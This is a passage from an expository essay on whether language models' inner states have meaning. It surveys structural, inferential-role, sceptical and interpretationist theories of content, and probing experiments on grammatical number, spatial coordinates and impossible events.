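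Williams also proposes an experiment to tell the explanations apart. A researcher would change the geometry of the activations to match the world more closely, then change it to match the statistics of text more closely, and see which change helped the model more. This works only where the two structures differ. For example, Australia probably occurs with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. For colours, one might look for pairs that look very different but often occur together, as red and blue may do in writing about flags. "Helped" has to mean more probable text for a model trained only on prediction, and more accurate answers for a model trained on ratings. The closest existing experiment altered what seemed to be models' states for the locations of cities, but it didn't compare this with a change towards the statistics of text.

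### Do different models converge on one structure?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world. If language models and vision models ended up with the same structure, it would be hard to dismiss that structure as a peculiarity of text.

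To test this, Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The dot product of two items' activations measures how similar the items are for a model, and the table of these similarities is the model's kernel. For each image, they calculated the overlap between its nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, the two models share one or two on average. Chance would give a score of about 0.01 among 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

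They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. Some learning methods make the similarity of two items a and b approach

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the items occur near each other. Such a learner would arrive at the same kernel from pictures as from descriptions. Huh and colleagues found that colours which occur together in photographs yield roughly the same layout as language models do, and both resemble the perceptual one. The real world doesn't meet the assumption, though. No photograph corresponds to the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

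Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another way to compare kernels, measures how well the two whole tables match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models get higher scores without being more alike. When activations have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, even unrelated models have a positive CKA score. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, which makes a high best score more likely by chance.

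Their correction is to shuffle the captions among the images, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. They then take a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and treat it as zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Negative results also count as zero. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes about 0.08. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

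You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this draws the distinction in the wrong place. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and checked which links the networks shared. This measure is global but ignores exact distances, and it too rose with capability after the correction. When they also required the distances to agree closely, less than 6% of the alignment remained, and the rise with capability became weaker. So models' representations increasingly match in which items are related, but much less in how far apart those items are. On a structural theory, this limits the content the models could share.

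Landau and Keren object that even perfect alignment would not determine what the aligned states represent. The disjunction problem remains, because two models that both place badly lit horses among the dogs have matching kernels whether or not that placement is a mistake. Landau and Keren recommend finding out which states carry the content, which later processes use those states, and for what task.

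That argument shows that we can't infer content from alignment. Alignment is still relevant to Williams's rival explanations. It makes coincidence less likely, and because some of the vision models had learned from images alone, the structure they share with language models can't come only from habits of writing. But this evidence about where the structure came from doesn't show what the model does with it, which is what matters for exploitation.

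### Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

A structural theory needs something outside the system for the inner pattern to match. Inferential role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986 under the name "conceptual role semantics", instead explains a symbol's meaning by its role in the thinker's inferences. For example, a symbol means "and" because a thinker who accepts "A and B" is ready to infer A and to infer B, and one who accepts both A and B separately is ready to infer "A and B". Block also used the example of f = ma. The equation doesn't define force, mass or acceleration separately, but students learn all three by learning to use it with other equations.

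The theory offers a reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus taps an underwater cable that carries messages between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages and eventually answers one speaker in place of the other. It could use the word "coconut" convincingly but could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings.

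Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing can exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having in mind everything it could apply to. A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something a person or ant pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

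They argue that text can teach such roles because human thoughts with those roles produced it. In the same way, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also draw an analogy to mathematics, where one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one dimension over time. This shows that a limited record can be enough to reconstruct a system, but it doesn't show that text is enough to learn these roles.

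On this theory, a model's history matters only because it shaped the model's current organisation. Two models with identical weights would have states with the same roles, and Swampman could think as soon as he appeared. Evidence that a model's states have content has to come from how those states affect one another. Millière and Buckner question whether the correlations a model learns from prediction amount to inferential roles. For example, the word "salt" makes "pepper" likely, but people don't infer pepper from salt. To have states with inferential roles, a model would have to treat what follows from a claim differently from what merely tends to accompany it.

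### Holism

If a concept's content depends on all its inferential connections, then changing one connection changes the content of that concept and, because concepts are connected to one another, of the others too. Someone who learned that stamps can be digital would no longer mean the same thing by "letter". No two people would share a concept, and a developer who corrected one fact in a model would change everything the model represents.

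One reply is that only some connections determine content, but nobody has found an agreed way to say which ones. Piantadosi and Hill instead accept that content changes gradually. The concept of water gained connections when chemists discovered that water is H₂O, but it already had meaning. On this view, people need only have similar concepts to understand each other.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two roles seem to be similar only if some of their parts are identical. The measures of alignment partly answer this objection, because they compare two networks without matching individual units. But they give both networks the same words, or images with their captions, so they still rely on something outside the networks to pair the items. The measures also show that two networks can be only loosely similar.

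### Roles without truth conditions

A theory of content should explain why a belief that it is January is true only in January. The relations among the states for the twelve months don't determine which of them is about January, because the months form a circle. If we shift what every state stands for forward by one month, so that the state for January stands for February, all the intervals remain the same. Connections to the states for snow and New Year's Day may settle this, but only if those states already have their meanings. Newman's objection applies to the whole web of states, because its structure fits any collection with enough members.

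Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They also mention a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, in which a few examples linking words to a real domain were enough for language models to link the rest. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection. Once two neighbouring months have their meanings, the circle determines the other ten, so a rich structure may need only a few fixed points.

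The web of inferential relations still needs some fixed points, and they have to come from outside it. Block's theory included connections to sensory inputs and behaviour, which, as Millière and Buckner note, language models do not have in any straightforward sense. A model that receives images or operates software has something closer to these connections. For a model that does neither, the fixed points would have to come from the causal chains and training functions described by the earlier theories.

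Inferential role semantics applies more easily to logic and mathematics. The usual reading of "and" is the only one on which the rules for using it never lead from truth to falsehood. Arithmetic may be similar, because there is little doubt about which number a state represents if it plays the full role of 408 in adding, multiplying and comparing. The theory therefore explains thoughts about numbers better than causal theories do, and it explains any thoughts a model has about 17 × 24 better than any it has about Paris.

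## Views that judge a model without looking inside it

To apply any of the theories described so far, someone has to know what parts a model's inner states have, what training selected them for, or how they affect one another. Two groups think they can judge a model without this knowledge. Sceptics argue from how developers make language models and usually conclude that the models grasp no meanings, while interpretationists often conclude from the models' behaviour that the models have beliefs.

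### The dictionary and the octopus

The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret them. Stevan Harnad presented it in 1990, building on Searle's Chinese room, with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, and never to an actual horse or tree. Harnad proposed connecting the most basic symbols to things through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what "zebra" means from a description.

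Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for language models, because replacing symbols with lists of numbers doesn't connect anything to the world, but they think training can supply the connection. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but he admits that its abilities surprised him. He suspects that language, at the scale of a training corpus, contains regularities that help a model do better than anyone expected. This is a large concession, because the dictionary example is persuasive partly because the learner can't hold a conversation in Chinese. If text alone is enough for conversation, sceptics need another reason to think that meaning is missing.

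Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They illustrate this with an imaginary octopus that learns the patterns of messages on an underwater cable and then answers them. Part of their argument, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains, is that a model's sentences may follow the patterns of meaningful use, but the model communicates with them only if it intends to convey something.

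Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when one of the islanders asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that might never be caught. No performance could count against this version of the argument. It depends instead on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing. The argument is also about systems trained only on form, so as it stands it doesn't cover the many current models that learn from images as well as text, or from whether their code runs.

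### Titus and the statistics of words

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, compares explanations instead of relying on an intuition. She proposes that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states help to causally explain its behavior, a condition she calls the Functioning Criterion. A computer could meet it even if only the shapes of its symbols drive each step, provided that the best explanation of the steps refers to what the symbols mean.

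Titus's rival explanation is the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words systematically, so the positions of words in text correlate strongly with their meanings. A system sensitive only to the positions would therefore produce text that looks meaningful. This explanation attributes less to the system, and she prefers it until someone shows that it isn't enough.

She illustrates it with a problem from psychology. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia averaged the word vectors for the description and for each answer, and counted the answer closest to the description as the system's choice. Three sets of word vectors produced the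 same mistake. Bhatia suggested that people's judgments might rest on similar vectors. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur near the word "feminist" more often than near "bank teller", so the result doesn't require any sensitivity to what it is to be a feminist.

She extends the reply to transformers, which can summarise an article from cues such as repeated terms, first sentences of paragraphs and phrases like "I will argue that". She also doubts that training on human ratings changes much. After such training, InstructGPT, a close relative of the original ChatGPT, scored about twice as well on a truthfulness test, but nearly all the gain came from answers such as "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have been wrong.

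The argument works well for Linda, because averaging word vectors leaves little room for any other process. It is weaker for a model that writes a long working program. Nobody has identified the word statistics that would produce the program, so the Statistical Hypothesis does not yet explain this case. The two hypotheses may also be compatible, since a model might exploit the statistics of text by tracking what the text describes, as in the earlier example of three people in four rooms. Titus considers this the most interesting reply to her view and thinks interventions could support it. Her argument therefore supports a default position that evidence from inside a model could overturn.

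### Barenholtz on maps and word associations

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Elan Barenholtz imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown language, and an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. The algorithm would be a remarkable discovery, but nobody would know what the tablets meant. He thinks a language model is like this algorithm. It places each word in a space based only on the word's relations to other words. According to the summary of another of his essays, *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, a model "stores no facts, no model of the world". Unusually for a sceptic, he thinks much the same of brains, which in his view guide action without building an inner picture of the world.

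His experiments concern a well-known result from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained probes on the activations of Llama-2, a family of open models. The probes could predict where places are and when historical figures lived, and Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers that summarises which words appear near it in text. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors, so no network processed the name. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, which distinguish people or places that share a name. The scores below are for items not used to train the probes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always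 guessing the average.

| What the probe read | Latitude / longitude | Typical error in distance | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors do so well because most of the score comes from sorting places into broad regions. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of places there, would score about 0.96. Countries differ in their languages, institutions and neighbours, all of which affect the words that occur near a place's name. Within countries, every kind of vector ordered places poorly, though Llama-2's did best. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, no kind of vector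 predicted that continent's coordinates well.

He found something similar for emotions. In stories that did not name the character's emotion, averaged word vectors identified which of twelve emotions the character felt 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if the word "grief" never appears.

These results seriously weaken the inference from a probe's success to the model having a map, but they don't show that there is no map. Llama-2's typical error was less than a third of the article vectors', even though the article vectors came with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz says in the paper that he isn't claiming language models necessarily lack models of the world. The essay's claim that they store no facts is therefore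 much stronger than his evidence. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the finding that changing a particular set of neurons can make a model get a particular fact wrong.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Many sceptics argue that because developers trained the model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They object that it leaves out later training, which optimises a model for other things, and that it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the model does.

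The second mistake is to confuse the task a model performs with the algorithm it uses, which Marr treated as separate levels, so it would matter even if models had no training beyond prediction. A model could learn to predict the end of "17 × 24 = 408" by memorising the line or by multiplying.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and an influential but disputed theory holds that brains learn by predicting what their senses will register next. Nobody concludes that a person doing algebra is only reproducing or predicting sensations. The evolution example alone shows that a model trained to predict the next token isn't necessarily doing only that.

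Refuting a bad argument against a capacity doesn't show that the capacity exists. Some arguments from how models are built are also good. For instance, researchers can use complexity theory to prove that a transformer of a given kind can't solve certain problems without changes to its design or the way people run it. Butlin also avoids the fallacy in arguing that a text predictor represents only text, because a theory of content connects the training to the conclusion. A sceptic can argue from training only with a premise of this sort.

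### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

A chess player can predict a computer opponent's next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will do what makes sense given both. This is far easier than predicting the move from the physics of the computer's circuits or from its program. Daniel Dennett called this strategy "the intentional stance". He held that a system has beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in many different situations, and that there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real.

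Donald Davidson's version starts from someone interpreting a stranger's language from scratch. The interpreter has to work out the stranger's meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by assuming the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson thought an interpreter with all the relevant evidence could learn everything there is to know about the stranger's beliefs.

Suppose a user tells a model that a museum closes on Mondays, and later asks it to plan a Monday in the city. If we ascribe to the model the belief that the museum will be closed, we can predict that it will leave the museum out of the plan, suggest another day for a visit, and question a ticket dated Monday. Nobody could make these predictions by hand from billions of weights. Interpretationists think that to have the belief is to be predictable in this way across a wide enough range of situations.

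Davidson's views support attributing mental states to language models less clearly than Dennett's do. He thought that what people mean depends on how they interact with things an interpreter can also observe, and he criticised Turing's test because a typed conversation hides those interactions. A model that edits files the user can also open gives an interpreter more evidence than one that only chats.

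Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief, on which having a belief means fitting a profile of dispositions well enough, whatever inner machinery is responsible. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, for example, tends to say so, stays away on Mondays, infers that a friend who reports a Monday visit has made a mistake, and feels surprised to find the doors open. When someone fits the profile only partly, the best answer to whether they have the belief may be a list of the dispositions they have. The account therefore allows a graded answer for a language model, which could have the dispositions to speak, plan and infer, though it is doubtful that it feels surprise. Whether models' answers are stable enough to fit any such profile is an empirical question.

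### "It answered the question"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue from ordinary descriptions. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are good at recognising when someone has answered a question.
2. When they apply the same practice to language models, they find that the models answer questions, and they mean this literally.
3. This gives everyone an initial justification for believing it.
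4. Nothing can answer a question without a network of beliefs and intentions that make the act intelligible.
5. So the justification extends to the beliefs and intentions.

In her paper, Titus writes "answer*" when the subject is a machine, to mark a technical use of the word that leaves open whether it applies literally. She also gives reasons to doubt that judging minds by behavior is as reliable for machines as for people. Users of ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, felt strongly that it understood them, though few people today would say that it did. In one experiment, people attributed more of a mind to robots that acted faster.

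A critic can also reverse the argument. If answering requires beliefs, then anyone who doubts that a model has beliefs should also doubt that it literally answers, and should say instead that it produces text people can use as an answer. Cappelen and Dever need the claim that a model answers to be better supported than the doubt that it has beliefs. That kind of assumption is plausible for people, since nobody seriously doubts that people have beliefs, but it is the point in dispute for models.

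In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to behavioural evidence in general. He argues that engineers built language models to produce the signs by which people recognise intelligence, so using those signs to test the models is circular. This is a good objection to any test that a convincing imitation could pass. It has less force when success doesn't depend on seeming human, as when a program has to run or a proof has to be valid.

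### Blockhead and the size of the table

In his best-known objection to behavioural tests, from 1981, Ned Block describes a machine that philosophers call Blockhead. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up replies. If ascribing beliefs to Blockhead is the best way to predict its replies, interpretationism seems to imply that it has beliefs, which almost nobody wants to accept.

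Defenders of behavioural evidence reply that no table could store a response for every possible conversation. Suppose only ten words would make sense at each point in a conversation. A 100-word exchange could then go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that converses sensibly at that length must therefore produce its replies in some other way.

The reply is correct about every machine that anyone could build, so open-ended conversation is good evidence that a system is not just looking up its answers. But Block was arguing against defining thinking in terms of behaviour. If Blockhead would not think even in a universe large enough to hold it, then thinking is more than behaving in the right way. Behaviour could still be evidence of thinking, as a fever is evidence of an infection. An interpretationist can maintain that Blockhead would have beliefs,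 or can add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour, which means giving up the claim that inner workings are irrelevant.

### What models memorise and what they discover

A language model could still be a partial Blockhead that stores a great deal of text and adapts it slightly. Models do memorise some training passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite studies which found that models also produce outputs absent from their training text and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The limit is unsurprising, since a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of training text averaging four bytes each take up 60,000 gigabytes. Even very efficient compression couldn't fit all of that text into the weights.

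A machine can produce new text just by shuffling words, so novelty alone is not impressive. Producing something both new and correct is much harder. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and two points share each pair. Some other arrangements do slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that none does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

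The disproof refutes the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written. It also counts against some views that compare models to libraries. Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" more than as minds, but nobody could have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written it. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* sets out a related view, named after the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that models pass on human discoveries but face sharp limits in making useful discoveries themselves. The claim about limits is now false as a general claim about discovery. However, it rests on the argument that models can't learn by experiment because they lack direct contact with the world, and a result in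 pure mathematics doesn't test that argument.

A subtler sceptic says that models interpolate: they handle cases close enough to their training examples and fail elsewhere. Whether the disproof refutes this depends on what "close enough" means. The disproof presumably combines known techniques, as most proofs do, so someone could call it interpolation between them, but by that standard most human mathematics is interpolation too. The sceptic's claim is testable only if the sceptic says in advance which cases count as close.

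The disproof doesn't affect the grounding problem, because a proof can be valid whatever its symbols stand for. The machine that simplified formulas by counting brackets preserved truth without using any meanings. Titus's position is harder to assess. She explains sensible output by correlations between words and meanings in existing text, but it isn't obvious how those correlations would produce a long, correct argument for a conclusion that no text contained. The disproof doesn't show that her explanation fails, but it makes its lack of detail harder to excuse.

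### What would change their minds

Sceptics differ in how far evidence could change their conclusions. On Harnad's view, a robot that could recognise and handle the things it talked about would have grounded at least some of its words. Bender and Koller's central claim is a priori, so no performance by a system trained only on form could refute it. A critic has to challenge the argument itself or show that a given model learned from more than form.

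Titus would accept behaviour that word statistics can't plausibly explain. She would also accept interventions that confirm a causal description of the model in terms of meanings, if that description explains the model better than one based on word co-occurrence. In her view, a 2021 analysis of the language model BERT falls short, partly because it used a version already trained on examples labelled for the structure that the analysis found. Barenholtz asks for tests that separate a fact from the words that usually accompany it, such as a test that describes a place as being somewhere other than its name suggests. He also counts interventions as evidence.

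An interpretationist has reason to doubt a belief ascription when it no longer predicts the model's behavior. Ascribing the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays explains nothing if the model keeps sending the user there on Mondays. The ascription is also doubtful when an explanation that credits the model with less predicts better, as when a model solves a standard puzzle but gives the same answer after someone changes a detail that should reverse it. Cappelen and Dever's argument would fail if people don't mean "it answered" literally, or if their judgments about machines are unreliable. On Schwitzgebel's account, missing dispositions would count against ascribing a belief.

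None of this evidence requires looking inside the model. But someone who would stop attributing a belief to a system on learning that its answers came from a lookup table, as Blockhead's do, already accepts that what happens inside a system matters.

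## Does the model use the information that can be read from it?

Theories of content that look inside a system disagree about where content comes from, but they agree that the system has to use the state that has it. A classical symbol affects later steps through its form. In Millikan's theory a consumer acts on the signal, in Shea's the system exploits a correlation, and an inferential role consists entirely of what a thinker does with a state. Even Fodor, whose conditions on content mention only causes, thought of symbols as things that minds compute with. A language model's activations could therefore contain information about grammar or geography without representing either, if nothing later in the model depends on that information.

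### The job of a representation

Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms, until it breaks a circuit and switches the heating off. The bend varies with the temperature and controls the heating, but metal, heat and circuits are enough to explain the whole device, so saying that the bend represents the temperature adds little.

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asked what a representation does that a mere detector of this kind doesn't. Anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it works as one, which Ramsey called the job description challenge. Showing that the state reliably responds to one thing and causes another isn't enough. Ramsey thought that many of the neural states scientists call representations fail the challenge. He accepted as representations the maps and models that a system relies on because they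 resemble what they stand for. He also accepted intermediate results, such as the partial sums in a long multiplication, which make sense only as numbers that one step passes to the next.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites Ramsey's later complaint that researchers now count almost any cause between a network's input and output as a representation.

### Harding's three tests

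Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns widely shared philosophical conditions on representation into tests that researchers can run on a network. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to some task, if it meets three conditions:

1. The activations carry information about the property, so a probe can predict the property for inputs outside its training data.
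2. The system uses this information for the task. If a researcher removes the information and leaves everything else alone, the output gets worse in the way one would expect.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property. If they have the wrong value on some input and a researcher puts in the right one, the output improves in the way one would expect.

The phrase about expectations excludes general damage to the model. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If a researcher erases the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should end up at about 50% each. If the model gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the erasure, its prediction may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the researcher has damaged something else.

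Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined model that wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the internal value for that word from verb to noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

These tests are hard to carry out exactly because nobody knows how the later layers extract a given piece of information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The researcher erases a property until no plausible probe can recover it, then uses other probes to check that other properties remain. Nobody can try every probe or check every other property, so experiments only approximate the exact tests.

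The thermostat's strip seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions. Its bend carries information about the temperature, and bending it by hand disrupts the heating. If a candle beside the strip keeps the heating off in a cold room, straightening the strip turns it back on. Ramsey could therefore ask for more before calling the strip a representation, and Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition. However, a state that fails the second condition plays no role in the task.

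### Reading, erasing and correcting grammatical number

In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the missing verb should be "goes", because "boy" is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "go". The task requires information about the subject's number, so it suits the first two tests.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, an early transformer that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. BERT has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers at every position. At every layer, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers, could tell with almost no uncertainty whether a noun was singular or plural. The hidden verb's position contained none of this information at first but had most of it by the seventh layer.

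To erase number, the researchers removed from each activation vector r the part that lies along the probe's list of weights θ:

r′ = r − [(θ · r) / (θ · θ)] θ

For example, if r is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then θ · r is 4 and θ · θ is 2. Subtracting twice θ from r leaves (1, −1), whose weighted sum is zero. The probe now computes zero for every input, so it does no better than guessing. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. For nouns, they had to remove between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer.

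The table gives the fall in BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb, in percentage points.

| Layer at which they erased number | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the subject noun | 32 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

Removing the same number of random directions never lowered the score by more than six points, and usually didn't lower it at all. BERT therefore uses the information that the probes found. It seems to move this information from the noun to the verb in the first eight layers, because erasing it at the noun lowers the score only in earlier layers, and erasing it at the verb does so only in later ones.

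The zeros for the noun show that, from the ninth layer on, BERT's choice of verb no longer depends on the information at the noun's position. A probe can still use that information to tell almost perfectly whether the noun is singular. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that a state has no role in explaining behaviour if it cannot influence the parts of the system that produce the behaviour. After a transformer's last layer, no attention remains to carry anything from the noun to the verb, so whatever a probe finds at the noun there cannot affect the choice of verb.

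Information at one position can be useful even if erasing it there has no effect. By the eighth layer, the hidden verb's position contained the grammatical number, but erasing it there didn't reduce accuracy, presumably because later layers could recover it from elsewhere. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. It fell by up to 40 when they stopped every position from doing so, because much of the information had been reaching the verb through other words.

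They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a hidden verb, did not hurt the model's performance. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number from either, and that result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model uses one shared vehicle instead of two.

An earlier experiment comes close to the third test. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. When the network later chose the wrong verb form, probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. This suggested that the network had stored the wrong grammatical number from the start. The researchers paused the network just after the subject, compared a probe's prediction with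 the correct number, and shifted the activations slightly to move the prediction towards the correct one. They then let the network read on.

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, and its probabilities for the words between "estimate" and the verb had barely changed, so the correction was fairly specific. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but there were only 41 of them, so this was a rise from 32 correct to 35. On 369 nonsensical variants, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, the number correct rose from 261 to 279. About four in five of the original errors remained across both sets. The correction was small by design, and some errors may have had other causes.

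Between them, these networks pass all three tests for grammatical number, though the evidence for the third is weaker. The result also fits fairly easily with most theories of content, because grammatical number is a property of words. A model can represent it even if, as Butlin argued in 2021, training on text gives a model content only about text.

### When a probe learns the answers itself

A probe is a trained network, so it may succeed by learning the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this happens. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. ELMo's training could not have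 taught it these random labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large probe predicts random labels nearly as well, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a large probe did slightly better with the random rule than with the real one. Accounting for performance on random labels can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored a little higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between its scores on real and random labels was larger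 on the second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal control probe just memorises each word's label and ignores context. A large difference in performance between the two tasks might then partly reflect how unlike they are. Lasri and colleagues mention a more basic problem. Under a weak assumption, the activations contain as much information as the original sentence, including almost anything that someone could work out from it, so a probe can only show that the information is easy to extract.

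Researchers still use such controls. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels as a standard check, and others have adapted this check to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have learned only each activation's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

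### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether language models internally distinguish events that are improbable (cooling a drink with snow), impossible (cooling it with fire) and nonsensical (cooling it with yesterday). They used sentences that differ in only a few words, and took each model's activations at the final full stop. For two categories, such as improbable and impossible, they paired a sentence from each, subtracted one's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

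They then tried the directions on other collections of sentences. In the first collection, the impossible events broke laws of physics, such as baking a cake in a freezer. In another, they broke laws of biology. A third contained pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which use the same words in a different order. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even in telling improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%.

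The directions also reflect human uncertainty. People may disagree about whether cleaning a floor with a hat is impossible or merely odd. Where people were evenly divided, predictions based on the models' activations were too.

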